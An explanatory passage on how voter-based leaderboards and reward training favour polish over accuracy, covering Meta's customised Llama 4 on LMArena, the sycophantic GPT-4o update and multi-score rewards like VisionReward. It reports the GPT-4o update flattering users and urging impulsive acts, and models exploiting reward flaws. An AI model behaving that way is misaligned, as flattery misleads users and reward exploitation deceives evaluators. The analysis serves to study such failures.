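Training can go wrong even if voters care about the right things. Suppose one unit of accuracy is worth 100 Elo points to voters and one unit of polish is worth 50. A model's answers to the same prompt have a standard deviation of 0.4 units in polish but only 0.1 in accuracy, because it is easier to write a smoother answer than a more correct one. If the two vary independently and follow a normal distribution, picking the highest-scoring of $n$ answers raises dimension $k$ by an average of

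$$m_n\,\frac{w_k s_k^2}{\sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2 s_j^2}}.$$

Here $w_k$ is the value of one unit of dimension $k$ in Elo points, $s_k$ is the dimension's standard deviation, and $m_n$ is the average maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. For ten answers, $m_n$ is 1.54, so polish rises by 0.55 units and accuracy by 0.07. The score rises by 34 points, about 28 of them from polish, even though voters value a unit of accuracy twice as much as a unit of polish.

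Training in effect repeats this step by making the winning kind of answer more common and then comparing new answers. If more polished answers tend to be less accurate, with a correlation below −0.5, picking the winners makes the model less accurate while its score rises. Someone who sees only the score can't tell whether accuracy improved.

Length, formatting and a confident tone are all easy to adjust. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, a confident tone made raters overlook errors.

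### The Llama 4 that voters saw

On 5 April 2025, Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) announced that an "experimental chat version" of its model Llama 4 Maverick had scored 1417 on LMArena. The score put that version in second place, but it wasn't the one that people could download. Three days later, LMArena said in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customized for human preference. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the model's contests.

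In those contests, Maverick gave long, heavily formatted answers with many emoji, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The standard version joined the leaderboard soon afterwards and ranked 32nd on 12 April.

Meta told The Verge that it experiments with many versions and that this one was optimized for chat, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reported. The leaderboard's rules did not specifically forbid customized versions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied that the company had trained on test sets. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He also said he had had almost nothing to do with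 Meta's language models since the first Llama.

LMArena's adjustment for style lowered the experimental version of Maverick only from second place to fifth, still far above the standard version's 32nd. A friendlier tone, which the adjustment doesn't cover, may explain some of the remaining gap. The experimental version may also have been better in ways that users would value. Ranks exaggerate the difference, because many models on the list had similar scores. Still, anyone who chose Maverick because it ranked second got the standard version, not the experimental one that had been ranked.

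### Twenty-seven private versions

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed data on 2 million Chatbot Arena contests and identified 27 private Meta models on the site shortly before Llama 4 came out. Developers could test several variants and publish only the score of the one they released. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

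Such testing can raise a published score by luck alone. The researchers submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Arena replied, correctly, that the confidence intervals overlap and the difference is ordinary sampling error, but a developer who can choose between the two scores still benefits from it by publishing the higher one.

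The benefit is probably small and temporary. Arena estimates it at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it disappears as new votes arrive. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. A rating based on 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents has a standard error of about 6 points, so the highest of 50 such ratings would be about 14 points too high on average.

The simulation by Singh and colleagues suggests much larger gains, but the paper gives about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. More variants should give a larger gain, so the two figures can't both describe the same simulation. Arena adds that the result depends on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers chose arbitrarily.

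A gain that comes from voters' taste doesn't disappear with new votes. Developers often have to choose between candidates that are good at different things. Two versions of Aya-Vision-32B, each slightly better on different benchmarks, scored 1097 and 1059, although some of that gap may be luck. Arena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. But if voters choose among 27 candidates that differ more in polish than in accuracy, the winner will usually be the most polished one.

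Arena says that its testing rules have been public since March 2024 and apply to every developer. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes arrived. New votes can correct a score that was high by chance, but they don't stop developers from choosing models that suit voters' tastes. Willison objected that letting companies quietly drop their weaker variants encourages them to game the leaderboard.

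Singh and colleagues also tested what happens when a developer trains on Arena's data. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on three different mixtures of examples and compared each version's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on 500 Arena-Hard prompts. They also tested each version on MMLU.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
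| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, but the exam score didn't improve. This is good evidence that the gain was specific to Arena's kind of prompt, but weaker evidence that other abilities got worse, because the model with the most Arena data lost only 0.6 points on the exam. Arena notes that GPT-4o judged the contests on Arena-Hard, so the experiment doesn't show how much the model would gain with human voters.

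### The flattering GPT-4o

The clearest case of harm came from OpenAI's own feedback data. On 25 April 2025, the company released an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

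OpenAI was already training on several rewards, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

A small change in weights can make training encourage behavior it used to discourage. Suppose a flattering answer loses one point on the main reward and gains three from user ratings. If the ratings have 20% of the weight, flattery lowers the combined reward by 0.2 points (−0.8 + 0.6). At 30%, it raises the combined reward by 0.2 points (−0.7 + 0.9).

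OpenAI's checks before the launch didn't stop the update. Its automatic tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for flattery and trusted the users' positive response. It later called this the wrong decision. A vote between the old and new versions would probably have had the same problem as the user trial, because it would also have measured whether people liked the answers. OpenAI's account is a judgement made a week after the launch, and it doesn't include an experiment that removes only the new reward.

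### Training on separate visual scores

Developers can train on several scores if a single one hides such changes. Zhang and colleagues built their Multi-dimensional Human Preference dataset to predict separate scores for images. *VisionReward* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) divides people's judgements further, into 61 yes/no questions for images and 64 for video. Typical questions are whether the colours are beautiful and whether a person's hands are free of serious errors.

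Trained annotators judged 48,000 images and 33,000 videos, which gave the researchers about 5 million answers. They used these to train an AI model to answer the questions itself. The total reward is a weighted count of its "yes" answers:

$$R=\sum_i w_i a_i,\qquad a_i=\begin{cases}1&\text{if the answer to question } i \text{ is yes}\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The weights come from logistic regression on people's choices between pairs of outputs. Some weights came out negative because the questions overlap, and the researchers set those to zero. Adding up only the questions on one dimension gives a separate score for that dimension.

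Xu and colleagues then compared two ways of using these scores to train the video model CogVideoX-5B. Both ways used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of outputs to make the better one more likely and the worse one less likely. In the first version, the better video had to have a clearly higher total score. In the second, it also had to score at least as high on every dimension, which is close to the dominance rule from the previous section. Both versions used about 5,000 pairs and the same number of training steps.

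| Training | Alignment | Quality | Motion | Physics | Preservation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.733 | 0.660 | 0.053 | 0.344 | 0.653 | 4.303 |
| Pairs chosen by total | 1.697 | 0.680 | 0.034 | 0.356 | 0.741 | 4.515 |
| Pairs chosen by total and dominance | 1.766 | 0.688 | 0.042 | 0.356 | 0.721 | 4.573 |

Choosing pairs by total score raised the total but reduced alignment slightly and motion by 36%. In 1,456 of the 5,270 pairs chosen this way, the "better" video was worse on at least one dimension. The dominance rule prevented the loss of alignment and gave the highest total, but motion still fell by 21%.

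Motion fell even though the better video in each pair never had a lower motion score than the worse one. Perhaps the yes/no questions were too coarse to detect small differences in movement, or the model learned to make steadier videos by reducing movement.

A stricter rule, which required the better video in each pair to do at least as well on every question, didn't help. The total was 4.514, about the same as without a dominance rule. To find enough such pairs, the researchers had to accept smaller differences in total score, which may have made the pairs less useful for training.

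VisionReward both selected the training pairs and scored the results, so the table doesn't show whether people would notice the improvement. Some outside evidence comes from a smaller version of CogVideoX that Xu and colleagues trained with the dominance rule. It improved on three of the four VBench dimensions they reported, but they didn't report the score for the amount of motion, which would have been the most useful check.

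### One reward or several for text

*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) describes an early text model trained on separate rewards for relevance, factual accuracy and completeness. Relevance and completeness conflicted, since adding material can make an answer more complete but less focused. The three rewards eventually reached a balance. Leaving out one of the three rewards made the model's answers less complete.

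Zhang, Liu and colleagues compared single-score and multi-score training more directly. They trained one reward model on people's choices between answers and another to predict the separate ratings in HelpSteer2, minimizing the squared error. They then averaged the two models' outputs. They also trained a joint model on both tasks.

All the reward models started from the same small language model, Gemma 2B. The researchers tested them on prompts from a different collection, first by using their scores for reinforcement learning and then by using them to pick the best of up to 405 answers. A larger reward model, trained on preference data from the same collection as the prompts, stood in for human judges.

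Averaging the separate ratings led to steady improvement in both tests and worked better than a method that separates only quality and length. But it did worse than the ordinary single-score model when the task was to pick the best answer. The paper attributes this to a shortage of detailed ratings, which made the multi-score model less accurate. The joint model did best in both tests.

The joint model worked about as well when the researchers used only its overall score to train the language model. Learning to predict the separate ratings therefore seems to have made the overall score harder to exploit.

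This experiment can't show whether every quality improved, because the stand-in judge also gave only one score. The paper's theorem can't show this either. Under certain assumptions, it guarantees a minimum average across the separate ratings for any answer with a high overall score, but one rating can still fall if others rise. A plain average could even reward padding, because a higher verbosity rating in HelpSteer2 means a wordier answer.

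### Adding the scores up again

Developers need a rule for deciding which outputs to encourage in training, and the simplest is to average the scores on the separate dimensions. *Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation* (2026) describes a system that compares several images made from the same prompt. It calculates how often each image wins on each dimension, averages these win rates, and also uses an overall win rate.

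Suppose eight images are each compared with the other seven. One image wins all seven comparisons on beauty and six on coherence, but only two on alignment, so its average win rate is 71%. Another wins four of seven on every dimension and averages 57%. Training on this average would favour the first image even though it follows the prompt less well, and voters might favour it too. The developer can give alignment more weight, but then has to decide how much, which is the same problem a buyer faces.

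Developers can also train towards each separate score. VBench's steadiness scores favour videos in which nothing moves, and Rapidata's coherence question can favour images that leave out difficult lettering. These flaws are small in a benchmark that nobody trains on, but when the scores are used as a reward, the model can learn to exploit them without doing the job better. The reward also does nothing to stop the model from getting worse on dimensions that nobody measures.

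A developer can reduce this risk by keeping some tests out of training and using them only to decide whether to release a model. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery and block launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when users seem to like the model. A high approval rating then can't make up for a failed test, though it could if the two were combined in a weighted sum. But repeated attempts make such a test less reliable. If a bad model has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and a developer tests 20 equally bad versions independently, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.
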